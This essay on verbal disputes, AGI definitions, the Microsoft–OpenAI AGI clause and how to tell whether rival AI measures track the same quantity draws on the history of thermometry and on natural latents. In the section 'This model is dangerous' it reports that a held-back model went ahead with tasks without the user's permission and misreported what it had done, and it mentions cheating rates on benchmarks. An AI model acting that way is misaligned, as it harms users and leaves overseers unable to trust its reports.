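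The comparison with speed is imperfect, because physicists do not think any frame of reference is mistaken, whereas most people think some values are. Nearly everyone would think it wrong to rate a stranger's death as less severe than a broken window. If there are correct severities, a deployment has one true expected harm, though people may be unable to find it. Otherwise, its expected harm exists only relative to stated values. In either case, a regulator has to state the values it uses so that others can check the total.

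Some comparisons of danger do not depend on how severe we judge each harm to be. Once the filter is in place, model A has a 0.2 percent chance of contributing to an attack and a 10 percent chance of a leak, while model B's chances are 0.5 percent and 20 percent. B is more dangerous because both harms are more likely with it.

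## When is a dispute about an AI measure only about words?

Two people can agree about everything a model is likely to do, and about how bad each outcome would be, and still argue about whether the model is dangerous. Their dispute would be verbal, meaning that it arises wholly because they disagree about what a word means. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers worked out a way to recognise such disputes and get past them.

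He starts from a story that William James told in 1907. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves round it too, always keeping the trunk between them. Some people were arguing about whether the man goes round the squirrel, and James told them that it depends on what they mean by "going round". If it means being to the north of the squirrel, then to the east, the south and the west, the man does go round it. If it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left, he doesn't, because the squirrel's belly faces him the whole time. Nobody disagreed about where the man or the squirrel went, so once they had distinguished the two meanings, they had nothing left to argue about.

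On the simplest account, the two sides of a verbal dispute use the same sentence to make different claims. One side asserts the first claim, the other denies the second, and both would agree that the first is true and the second false. Chalmers calls such a dispute narrowly verbal, but he thinks some verbal disputes don't fit this description. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, quotes an example from Brendan Balcerak Jackson. An American says that more than seven billion people live on earth. A German who speaks English well replies that there are far fewer, because he thinks the English "billion" means the same as the German "Billion", a million million. Both intend the ordinary English meaning, so they contradict each other and the German is wrong, but they don't disagree about how many people there are.

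Chalmers therefore uses a wider definition. A dispute over a sentence is broadly verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about the meaning of some term in it. If they also disagree about the facts, the dispute is partly verbal. Agreement can be verbal too, as when two forecasters both expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030 but mean different things by the term.

Whether a dispute is only about words depends on what the people in it believe, as well as on the sentence they dispute. In the earlier example, two teams compared models A and B as programmers, one using short exercises and the other using repairs to old software. Suppose they pool their results and make the same predictions about how each model would do on any further task. If they still argue about whether A is the better programmer, they are arguing only about words. Two other people may argue over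 the same sentence because one of them suspects that A saw the exercises in training, and that dispute is about A.

### The method of elimination

People can seldom define the words they use, so it is often hard to tell whether they mean different things. Chalmers's method of elimination gets round this:

1. Ban the disputed word and its synonyms.
2. Using the remaining words, look for a sentence that the parties still disagree about and that is part of what they were arguing about.
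3. If they find one, they can argue about that instead. If the new dispute might be verbal too, they can ban its key word and repeat the process.
4. If they find none, the dispute was verbal, unless they have simply run out of words.

Chalmers counts a remaining disagreement as part of the original one if settling it either way would also bring the parties to agree about the original sentence.

In *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, Chalmers contrasts a dispute about facts with a dispute about words. People who argue about whether Lee Harvey Oswald killed Kennedy can agree on what "killed" means and still disagree about what Oswald did. People who argue about whether Pluto is a planet usually agree about its size and orbit, and without the word "planet" they have little left to dispute. They might still disagree about whether astronomers should respect tradition. Resolving that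 could end the argument about Pluto, but only by settling how to use the word, so Chalmers doesn't count it as a further disagreement about Pluto.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, had independently described much the same technique in a 2008 blog post, "Taboo Your Words". He named it after a party game in which players describe something without using the obvious words. In one of his examples, Albert says that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says it doesn't. When they stop using the word "sound", Albert says that the tree makes the air vibrate and Barry says that nobody hears it, and both claims can be true.

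When two people offer rival definitions, they can use a quicker test, which Chalmers calls the subscript gambit. Suppose one says that a model's capability is its score on a fixed set of tests, and the other says it is the best result anyone can get out of the model. They call these capability-1 and capability-2 and stop using the word "capability" on its own. If they agree that capability-1 is easier to compare between companies and that capability-2 is a better guide to what a criminal could achieve, they may have no dispute about any model. But if one thinks that the two always rank models in the same order and the other doesn't, they have a dispute they can test.

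People often still want to know which of the two is really capability. Chalmers considers this reaction for terms such as "free will". He replies that once people agree about all the properties of both things, it is hard to see what could depend on the answer except the use of a word. He would rather ask what we want the concept for and which candidate serves that purpose best.

Gregory Lewis, who thinks there may be more to capability than our measures of it, might disagree. On Chalmers's method, he would have to say what more there is without using the word "capability". He could partly do so. One of his complaints about counting capability in minutes was that it makes a single version update a larger advance than everything before it, and people can argue about that by comparing what each model was newly able to do.

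### "AGI has arrived"

When OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the age of AGI and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) reports that the ARC Prize Foundation said on launch day that it was not claiming Astra was AGI, though the model had just set a record on the foundation's benchmark.

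Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has many definitions. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* explains that the term caught on around 2000 among researchers who thought their field had become too focused on single tasks such as chess. One proposed test was whether a machine could enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Machines kept struggling with physical objects, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that common definitions then narrowed to what a person could do at a computer. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

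Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, sorted definitions by what they count as an achievement. The paper then tested a common claim against each group, that the systems of 2024 and 2025 were AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. With subscripts added, the verdicts were:

| Term | What a system has to do | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
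| AGI-1 | Outperform people on a chosen set of mental tasks | Yes, if the set is broad enough |
| AGI-2 | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Undecided without evidence that it can replace workers broadly |
| AGI-3 | Reach the "Competent" level across many tasks on Google DeepMind's scale | No, only "Emerging" |
| AGI-4 | Match a well-educated adult in all ten areas of a theory of human abilities | No, because of gaps such as long-term memory |
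| AGI-5 | Learn unfamiliar tasks as efficiently as people do | No, since the best competition entry solved 24 percent of puzzles that people find easy |

Some people reject the idea of a single definition, so they give no verdict. Aguilera Briones did all the sorting and scoring alone and says that others still need to test the framework, but the definitions plainly disagree. Of the last three, the paper says, "These are not three estimates of one quantity. They are three quantities." A good reason to accept this is that the definitions count different things, such as breadth of performance or efficiency of learning. Different verdicts alone wouldn't be enough to show it, because two people who draw the line for "tall" at different heights also give different verdicts, even though both are talking about height.

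Suppose that Maya says AGI has arrived with Astra and Leo says it hasn't. They stop using the words "AGI", "general intelligence" and "human-level", and find that they agree about the test results. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model in unfamiliar environments without telling it the rules, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. It took about half as many actions per level as people did, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) reports that it scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which is closer to real office work. Maya meant that Astra learns well, and Leo meant that it often fails at long, messy jobs. Neither denies the other's point, so that part of their dispute was only about words.

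They may still disagree about whether Astra can do office work. Maya thinks a firm could hand most of its office jobs to Astra tomorrow and leave it unsupervised, whereas Leo thinks the firm would have to rehire people within months. They could each forecast, for example, how many bookkeepers will still have jobs two years after their firms adopt Astra. If a wrong forecast would change either person's mind about whether AGI has arrived, the original dispute was only partly about words. If Maya would still say that AGI is here because Astra learned the games, and Leo would deny it whatever happened to the bookkeepers, their forecasts are about a separate question.

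Aguilera Briones argues that we can't count on better systems to end the dispute over AGI, because the definitions reflect different values. But better systems can change the answers to the subscripted questions, and some answers have probably changed already, since Astra now learns the ARC environments more efficiently than people do. Just as James's friends would have agreed if the squirrel had sat still, people would have little to argue about if a system met every definition in the table.

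### "AI progress is exponential"

Some people use "exponential" to mean "very fast", while others use it to mean growth by the same factor every year. They can settle a disagreement over the word in a minute, but disagreements over "progress" are harder to settle.

Suppose one analyst says that AI progress is exponential and another says that it is steady. The first means METR's time horizon in minutes, and the second means the Epoch Capabilities Index, which roughly follows the logarithm of the horizon. Once they say which measure they mean, both can accept that the horizon has grown roughly exponentially and the index has risen at a roughly steady rate, which resolves most of their dispute about the past.

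The remaining question is whether the speed-up since 2024 was in the models or in the tests. The answer affects what to expect from models on work that no test covers.

The analysts may also disagree about the future. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings beyond the best public models' 27 hours. If the first analyst thinks the horizon will keep doubling every 3.6 months, she will expect models to reach a month's work in nine or ten months. If her colleague thinks the doubling time will lengthen to seven months, he will expect it to take about a year and a half. They can state this disagreement without using the words "exponential" or "progress", and they will find out who was right.

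### "This model is dangerous"

In late September 2026 OpenAI held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Infobae, Saachi Jain, who is responsible for safety systems there, said that in tests the model sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and didn't always report accurately what it had done. Suppose Carla calls this model dangerous and Dev says it isn't.

Carla and Dev agree not to use the words "dangerous", "safe" and "risky". Carla then says that the model is inclined to go beyond its instructions. Dev agrees, but says that it can't do much damage while a few testers check everything it does, and Carla accepts that. She meant the model's propensity and he meant the expected harm in one deployment, so they have no dispute yet.

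They may find one when they consider a wider release. Suppose OpenAI gave the model to ten million customers and let it use their email and bank accounts. Carla expects at least 10,000 of them to lose more than £100 in the first month because the model did something they hadn't asked for, and Dev expects fewer than 100 customers to. They disagree about how much harm the release would do, and a small trial could begin to settle that.

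They could also agree on a figure of 1,000 and still disagree about what to do. Carla thinks the company should withhold the model, while Dev thinks the company should release it because many more people would benefit. More data about losses wouldn't settle this, since they already agree about the losses.

### When the words run out

Carla and Dev could try banning "should" as well, but they would have trouble saying what they still disagreed about, because the words left to them, such as "ought" and "right", mean nearly the same thing. If they stopped there, they would have to call their dispute verbal, which seems wrong. Chalmers therefore makes an exception for people who have no other words for their disagreement. He calls a dispute bedrock if it is substantive and no disagreement in more basic terms underlies it. His examples include disputes about whether an act is right and whether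 mice are conscious.

Chalmers thinks people can rarely claim that a dispute is bedrock. If two people disagree about whether a vehicle is a car but agree on everything else about it, they are surely arguing about the word "car". "AGI" seems to be like "car", because people who use it can usually say what such a system would do. "Dangerous" is only partly like this, because people often use it both to predict harm and to say that someone ought to prevent it.

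Cohnitz thinks this exception exempts too many disputes. He uses an example from Chalmers's other work, in which two apples are on a table. Humans say that there are two objects on it, while Martians say there are three because they also count the pair as an object. The obvious remedy is to say that there are two h-objects and three m-objects. But if humans and Martians each have a basic concept of existence that they cannot analyse any further, the humans might go on insisting that the third object doesn't really exist and the Martians that it does, and no new vocabulary would help.

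Chalmers's account would count this dispute as substantive. But Cohnitz thinks that the two sides are talking past each other and that neither can acquire the concept needed to notice this. He calls this a deep conceptual disagreement. In a shallow one, both sides already have the concepts they need, and drawing the distinction would end the dispute.

If Cohnitz is right, the method of elimination is better at showing that a dispute is verbal than at showing that it is substantive. When a dispute vanishes once people draw a distinction, we have good reason to call it verbal. If it persists, they may disagree about the world or may only have different basic concepts, and Cohnitz admits that telling these apart takes independent evidence. Arguments about whether a language model really understands a text might come from such a difference in concepts. Two people could agree about everything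 the model writes and how it works inside, and still find each other's views baffling.

He also doubts that everyone who uses a word has beliefs about its meaning, as Chalmers's definition seems to require, because young children use words before they can think about what words mean. Cohnitz looks instead at how people are disposed to apply a word to different cases. Maya and Leo could apply this idea by each going through a list of fully described imaginary systems and marking the ones they would call AGI. If their answers still differed after careful thought, they would have good evidence that they mean different things by the term.

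### Arguing about what a word should mean

People sometimes keep arguing even when they know they use a word differently. In 2013 the philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell called this metalinguistic negotiation. In an example they borrow from Peter Ludlow, sports fans argue about whether Secretariat, a champion racehorse, was an athlete. The fans all know what the horse did but disagree about whether the word "athlete" should cover horses, and they care because being called a great athlete is an honour.

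The United States had a dispute of this kind in 2026. On 29 September President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to say "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new word has the same legal definition as the old one for now, as Infobae explains. The next day Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". The two men were choosing between words with very different associations, and they needn't have disagreed about what any system can do.

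Chalmers allows for arguments about how to use a word, which he places under "the ethics of terminology", a phrase from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. There are good and bad reasons for using a word one way rather than another, but tests of AI models can supply only some of them. For example, someone may want "AGI" to apply only to autonomous systems because she thinks they need stricter rules, but she would do better to argue for the rules directly.

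In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that some arguments of this kind never end. He called the concepts they concern, such as art and democracy, essentially contested. Calling a country democratic credits it with an achievement that has several parts, such as equality among citizens and active participation in politics. People can reasonably disagree about which part matters most, and no further facts about the country will settle the disagreement. Gallie also required that rival users of such a concept accept a common original example.

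Aguilera Briones finds that intelligence, and so general intelligence, meets several of Gallie's conditions. Calling something intelligent praises it, the concept has many parts, and people revise it as new cases come up. The paper leaves open whether the concept has a shared original example, though the human mind is an obvious candidate. Even so, "AGI" seems less deeply contested than "democracy". Researchers would lose little by dropping the term and talking separately about learning, autonomy and paid work, but it is hard to imagine doing politics without the term "democracy".

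### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

A word is harder to give up once it is in a contract. Chalmers accepts that a verbal question can then have serious practical consequences. For almost seven years, valuable rights and payments depended on the meaning of "AGI" in OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft.

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) begins in July 2019, when Microsoft first invested in OpenAI. OpenAI announced that it intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Its charter already defined AGI in terms of economically valuable work, but didn't specify which work counts or who decides. OpenAI later gave the decision to the six members of its non-profit board. VentureBeat reported that once they determined the company had attained AGI, the system would fall outside Microsoft's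 licence, so OpenAI could cut Microsoft off from its most valuable product by deciding that the word "AGI" applied to it.

An undisclosed 2023 agreement defined AGI more precisely. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that under it OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder.

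The profit condition is absurd as an account of general intelligence. It made more sense in a contract, because it protected the investors' returns and an amount of money is much easier to agree on than an amount of intelligence. The European Union made a similar choice when it attached a legal presumption to training compute. But the contract referred to profits that the systems were *able* to generate, so the parties could still have argued about whether a system met the condition.

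In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The new agreement also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products to 2032, including models developed after AGI, so a declaration no longer threatened Microsoft's access to them (OpenAI, 2025). But if the panel confirmed AGI, the companies' revenue-sharing agreement would still end, and so would Microsoft's right to OpenAI's confidential research methods, unless that right had already expired in 2030. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for establishing it had not changed.

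Two months later OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the clause. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, and Microsoft was concerned that this might breach their contract. Under the terms that Microsoft (2026) published on 27 April, OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty," a person familiar with Microsoft's position says in The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026).

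Microsoft took in $10 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the three months to the end of September 2026, almost 11 percent of its sales, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Microsoft didn't disclose how much of this was its share of OpenAI's revenue and how much was payment for cloud services. Brockman made his remarks about AGI during those three months. Under the old terms, a formal declaration of AGI by OpenAI would have ended the revenue share if the panel had upheld it. The payments now continue whether or not anyone calls Astra AGI.

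## How can people find out whether they are measuring the same thing?

Microsoft and OpenAI avoided the question of what "AGI" refers to by deleting the word from their contract, but researchers who compare test results can't do that. Suppose Nina measures the programming ability of language models with short exercises, and Omar measures it with repairs to large, old programs. Chalmers's method of elimination would show them that they use different procedures, which they already know. They want to know whether the procedures have a shared referent, meaning one thing in the world that both measure. To find out, they need some idea of how a term comes to refer to anything.

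### Three ways to pick something out

On the oldest account, a term refers to whatever fits the description speakers associate with it. Putnam (1973) traces this to an ancient and medieval assumption that a concept is a list of properties, and a thing falls under the concept if and only if it has them all. Nina may mean "whatever makes a model good at short exercises" and Omar "whatever makes a model good at repairs", but one thing could fit both descriptions. People once had separate names for the bright object they saw before dawn and the one they saw after sunset, and both were Venus. Nina and Omar therefore can't find out whether they are measuring the same thing by comparing descriptions.

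Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that what a word refers to often depends more on a causal link to samples than on a description. Putnam imagined a planet like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its lakes isn't H₂O. In 1750 people on both planets would have described "water" in the same way, but each group would have been talking about the liquid on its own planet. On this account "water" means roughly "the same stuff as this". Nina and Omar could similarly point to some models that everyone considers good programmers and some that everyone considers bad, and mean whatever property distinguishes the two groups. They would then be talking about the same property even if they had quite different theories about it.

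Raatikainen explains that this appealed to some philosophers of science because people can compare two theories that refer to the same things, even when the meanings of the terms have changed. Many other philosophers have been critical. One difficulty is that samples share more than one property. The models that program well are probably also newer, larger and more expensive than the ones that program badly, so pointing at them doesn't show which difference someone means.

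Frank Ramsey, who tied probability to betting, also suggested a way to understand a term through its role in a theory. Suppose the theory is that training on code increases programming ability, which raises scores on both exercises and repairs and makes customers accept more of a model's programs. Now replace the term with a variable:

There is an x such that training on code increases x, x raises both scores, and x makes customers accept more programs.

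The sentence no longer contains the disputed term, but people can still check whether it is true. David Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, turned this kind of sentence into a definition, under which programming ability is the x that does all these things. He thought that defining a term in words people already understand supports the realist, who takes the term to name something, and he was not trying to "dispense with theoretical entities".

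If exactly one thing fills the role, and each test responds to it, Nina and Omar are measuring the same thing. But they have to agree on the role. *Theory-Dependent Terms* (Papineau 1996) discusses the worry that nothing separates the assumptions that define a term from those that merely happen to be true of what it refers to. For example, if customers rejected the programs of high-scoring models, Nina could say that programming ability doesn't please customers, and Omar could say the tests don't measure programming ability.

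Even so, this account is the most useful one for people with rival tests, because it gives them several claims to check. It is also the closest to what happened with temperature.

### How temperature became one quantity

Hasok Chang tells the history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). In 1693 Edmond Halley complained that each thermometer maker kept his own standard, "without any agreement or reference to one another". To compare instruments, people needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. A set of NYU lecture slides on Chang's book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, lists 22 proposed fixed points, including melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the hottest water in which someone can hold a hand still.

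Checking that butter always melts at the same temperature seems to require a thermometer. People began with their senses. They then built thermoscopes, unnumbered tubes in which fluid rises and falls with temperature, and trusted them because they mostly agreed with sensation. A thermoscope could also correct sensation. If you keep one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to one hand and warm to the other, but the thermoscope stays at one level. People could then use thermoscopes to check which events always happened at the same temperature, and use two of those events as fixed points for a numbered scale. Chang calls this epistemic iteration. People start from a standard they don't fully trust and use it to build a better one, which may show that the first was sometimes wrong.

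Even boiling water was a poor fixed point for thermometers at first. Granados Mateo (2026), in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, recounts that the Royal Society appointed a committee in 1776, when the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water. Air pressure explained only part of the difference. Jean-André De Luc of Geneva spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to get the air out, and the water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled. In 1812 Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 101.232°C in a glass vessel and at 100.000°C in a metal one. The practical solution was to hold the thermometer in the steam instead of the water. Around 1880 John Aitken found that this is reliable only if the air contains dust, because steam in dust-free air can cool below its usual temperature without condensing.

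Thermometers that agreed at the fixed points still disagreed between them. NYU's slides give Chang's figures for three liquids, in degrees Celsius:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The thermometers have to agree at 0 and 100, because their makers marked the tubes at those points. To decide which thermometer is correct between them, we need the law that relates the liquid's height to temperature, but we can't test that law without already knowing the temperature.

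De Luc tried to get round this by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating the resulting temperature. When the calculated temperature was 40 degrees, a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol thermometer 33.7 and a water thermometer 19.2, so he preferred mercury. But he had assumed that every degree takes the same amount of heat, and John Dalton's theory of heat implied that it doesn't.

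In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers without relying on theory. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer measures temperature, all thermometers of that type should at least agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Thermometers filled with air at different densities agreed to within about 0.3 degrees up to 340°C. This didn't prove that air thermometers gave the true temperature, and a thermometer filled with a different gas differed from the air thermometer by almost 3 degrees at about 320°C.

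Regnault's requirement depends on what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property can't have two values in the same situation. Regnault's test could also have been inconclusive, because every type of thermometer might have failed it, or two types might have passed but given different readings.

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, supplied a definition that mentions no particular substance. In the 1854 version, an ideal engine takes in heat Q₁ at temperature T₁ and gives out heat Q₂ at a lower temperature T₂, and

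T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

This gave temperature a ratio scale. Nobody can build the ideal engine, but the behavior of an ideal gas would match the definition. Thomson and James Joule forced real gases through a narrow opening and measured how much they cooled, since an ideal gas would not cool. They used the results to calculate how far an air thermometer departs from the absolute scale. The difference is about 0.4 degrees at 300°C, according to NYU's slides.

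The calculation treated readings from an air thermometer as absolute temperatures in order to correct the air thermometer, which looks circular. But the resulting error is small, and physicists can repeat the calculation with the corrected temperatures. The circularity is harmless if the corrections keep shrinking and thermometers with different gases converge on the same temperatures.

### What AI measures have so far

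Some AI measures have fixed points, such as the two models that set the scale of Epoch AI's capabilities index. A model whose parameters stay the same is a good reference object, but its results depend on how it is run, just as the temperature at which water boils depends on the vessel. For example, GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with software that preserved its reasoning. A proper fixed point would therefore have to specify the model, its software, its instructions and the limits on how long it may work.

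Regnault's requirement is harder to meet. Compute meets it fairly well once people agree on which operations to include, but cheating rates don't. Claude Opus 5.5 had a much higher rate on CheatBench than on Gray Swan's test, so if it has a single cheating rate, at least one of the tests measures it incorrectly. Capability benchmarks have a similar problem, even when they share a label.

Broad averages do better. A smooth curve converts Epoch AI's index into METR's time horizon, much as the table above converts alcohol readings into mercury readings. But nobody has a definition of capability like Thomson's definition of temperature, one that doesn't depend on any particular test and so gives a reason to prefer one scale's intervals to another's.

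### Testing two measures against each other

Even without such a definition, Nina and Omar can start by running both tests on the same models and checking whether the results agree. If two procedures measure the same quantity, the result of one should determine the result of the other, within error, wherever both work. Bridgman required this before two procedures could share a name.

Two thermometers can measure the same temperature and give different numbers, if one is in Celsius and the other in Fahrenheit. Matching numbers can also be meaningless, as when a thermometer in someone's mouth and a tape measure around his belly both read 37. That match disappears with a change of units, since 37°C is 98.6°F and 37 inches is 94 centimetres. Green, in *Operationism again*, uses the example of the thermometer and tape against R. C. Grace, who thought that psychologists had rescued operationism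 in the 1950s by requiring several operations for each concept. Green agrees that taking several measures is good practice, but argues that there must be something apart from the measures for them to converge on.

So Nina and Omar should ask whether one score predicts the other across many models. Suppose they test five, with 1,000 items in each test so that chance moves a score by only a point or two. They also give the models a law exam. The results, in percent, are:

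| Model | Exercises | Repairs | Law exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 12 | 45 |
| Q | 55 | 20 | 50 |
| R | 65 | 30 | 70 |
| S | 80 | 42 | 75 |
| T | 90 | 56 | 90 |

The exercises and the repairs put the models in the same order and correlate at 0.99, but agreement over a limited range may not continue outside it. Mercury and air thermometers agree well between 0 and 100°C but can differ by 10 degrees at 350°C. Agreement can also result from how the measures were set up, as it did at the two ends of the thermometer table.

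A bigger problem is that the law exam correlates with the exercises at 0.97 and with the repairs at 0.98. Any two tests would agree in this group of models, perhaps because the newer models are better at everything. Zhu's correlations showed much the same for real benchmarks, so a strong correlation between two programming tests is not enough to show that they share anything beyond what all the tests share.

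In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring at least two properties, each by at least two unlike methods, and comparing all the correlations. The methods should differ because a shared format could otherwise explain why two measures agree. For example, a multiple-choice programming quiz should correlate with a week of programming work, and more strongly than it does with a law quiz in the same format. If the programming quiz correlates at 0.6 with the week's work and at 0.8 with the law quiz, it seems to measure skill at quizzes more than skill at programming.

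Agreement between different methods can be strong evidence that they measure the same thing. In the 18th century the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics used other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool, and got much lower temperatures. Wedgwood's figures were far too high. But according to Chang, whom NYU's slides quote, each of the critics' standards was "as poorly established as Wedgwood's own", and their main strength was that they agreed with each other.

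Two measures can wrongly pass or wrongly fail this test. Unlike methods may agree because they share a flaw, for example if a model saw the answers to both during training. The result also depends on which other properties the researchers choose for comparison. If law and programming both draw on a general ability to reason, two good measures of that ability will rightly agree with a law exam.

A better way to separate programming from everything that improves along with it is to change one model and see how both scores change. Nina and Omar train model R on thousands of new short exercises. Its score on the exercises rises from 65 to 85, but its score on the repairs rises only from 30 to 31. Based on the table, a model that solves 85 percent of the exercises should complete about 49 percent of the repairs. They start again from the original R and train it to read unfamiliar code. This time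 the exercise score rises to 75 and the repair score to 38, which is on the line between R and S, while the law exam score stays at 70. Both programming scores seem to depend on something that the law exam doesn't measure, and the exercise score also seems to depend on practice at short exercises.

Green's example fails this test because a cold drink lowers the thermometer's reading but not the tape's. Tests of unrelated skills could still pass it, though, since training R on ten times as much text of every kind might raise all the scores. Measures of the same thing can also fail. Breathing on a thermometer's bulb raises the reading, but that doesn't show that the thermometer never measured the temperature of the room. Similarly, the drill on short exercises may have spoiled a measure that works for models without such practice.

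The last check is to use both tests to predict a third outcome, such as how often customers accept a model's work. If programming ability makes customers accept more programs, both tests should predict acceptance. If the tests measure the same thing, adding the score from one to a precise score from the other should improve the prediction very little. Suppose that, in a larger group of models, the repair scores alone explain 64 percent of the variation in acceptance. If adding the exercise scores raises this to 65 percent, they contribute almost nothing new, but if it rises to 80 percent, they must contain other information that helps predict acceptance.

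If adding a second measure improves a prediction, the second measure might only be another reading of the same thing. Two imprecise thermometers in one room, for example, predict its temperature better together than either does alone. Two measures can also predict the same outcome without measuring the same thing, as age and blood pressure do with heart attacks.

### Natural latents

The idea that one variable can make another uninformative can be stated exactly. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, use it to ask when one person's hidden variable must be translatable into another person's. Alice and Bob both predict two observations, X₁ and X₂, and agree on the probability of every combination of results. Each explains the results with a hidden variable, or latent, written Λ, but their latents may be quite different.

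Wentworth and Lorell define two conditions on a latent. The first is mediation. Once you know the latent, neither observation tells you anything more about the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The second is redundancy. You can work out the latent from either observation alone:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A latent that meets both conditions is called natural. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. If two chunks of the gas are some distance apart, you can find the temperature very precisely from either one. Once you know it, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one chunk are practically no help in predicting those in the other.

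If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, the theorem guarantees that Bob's latent determines Alice's. Mediation means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's latent, so anything the two observations have in common must already be in it. Alice's latent is something they have in common, because it can be determined from either one alone, so it must be in Bob's latent too.

If Alice's latent satisfies mediation, she has this guarantee only if her latent is natural. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because once he knows X₁, X₂ adds no information about it. If Alice's latent has to be a function of Bob's whatever he chooses, it must therefore be a function of X₁ alone. Bob could also choose X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ alone too. These two conditions together make up redundancy. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

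This is close to what people should want when they ask whether two measures refer to the same thing. It doesn't settle the units, because each latent would still determine the other if Alice used degrees and Bob used 10 raised to the number of degrees. So it wouldn't answer Gregory Lewis's question about whether progress is steady or exponential.

The conditions can also hold approximately, and Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Carol has a coin of unknown bias. She flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always have the same majority unless the coin is almost fair. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem implies that someone who knows the bias is uncertain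 about that majority by at most about 0.12 bits.

To use the theorem, Alice and Bob have to agree on their predictions and on how to divide the evidence into X₁ and X₂. Nina and Omar may not agree on these yet. If some models have practised short exercises and others haven't, you can no longer estimate whatever the repairs depend on from an exercise score, so redundancy fails. Even if both conditions hold, the latent may not be the one Nina and Omar wanted. Their shared referent might turn out to be the developer's budget. Among models from many different years, the budget might come close to explaining all the agreement between two tests, and either score might be enough to estimate it.

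A more technical objection is that noise rules out exact natural latents. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, a forum post from June 2026, shows this in a simple case. Alice sees a random bit and Bob sees a copy of it, but noise replaces his copy 1 percent of the time. Their observations still share 0.955 bits of information, but there is no longer any informative variable that both can work out with certainty.

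Its sequel, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, calculates how close people can get. Suppose Alice and Bob each roll the same biased die many times. The bias explains all the agreement between their results, so mediation holds exactly. But Bob's rolls would double Alice's sample and halve the variance of her estimate, which would give her another half a bit of information about the bias however many rolls she already has. After a million rolls, that half bit affects only about the fourth decimal place, so people can share a quantity for practical purposes without ever having exactly the same figure for it.

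A more serious problem arises when people's predictions agree only approximately. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, which Wentworth posted in 2024, describes a channel that carries a million-bit message. Alice is almost sure that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost sure that the output is random. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰. By a standard measure of distance, their predictions are only about 50 bits apart, which is tiny compared with a million. Yet Alice's natural latent is the whole message and Bob's is empty.

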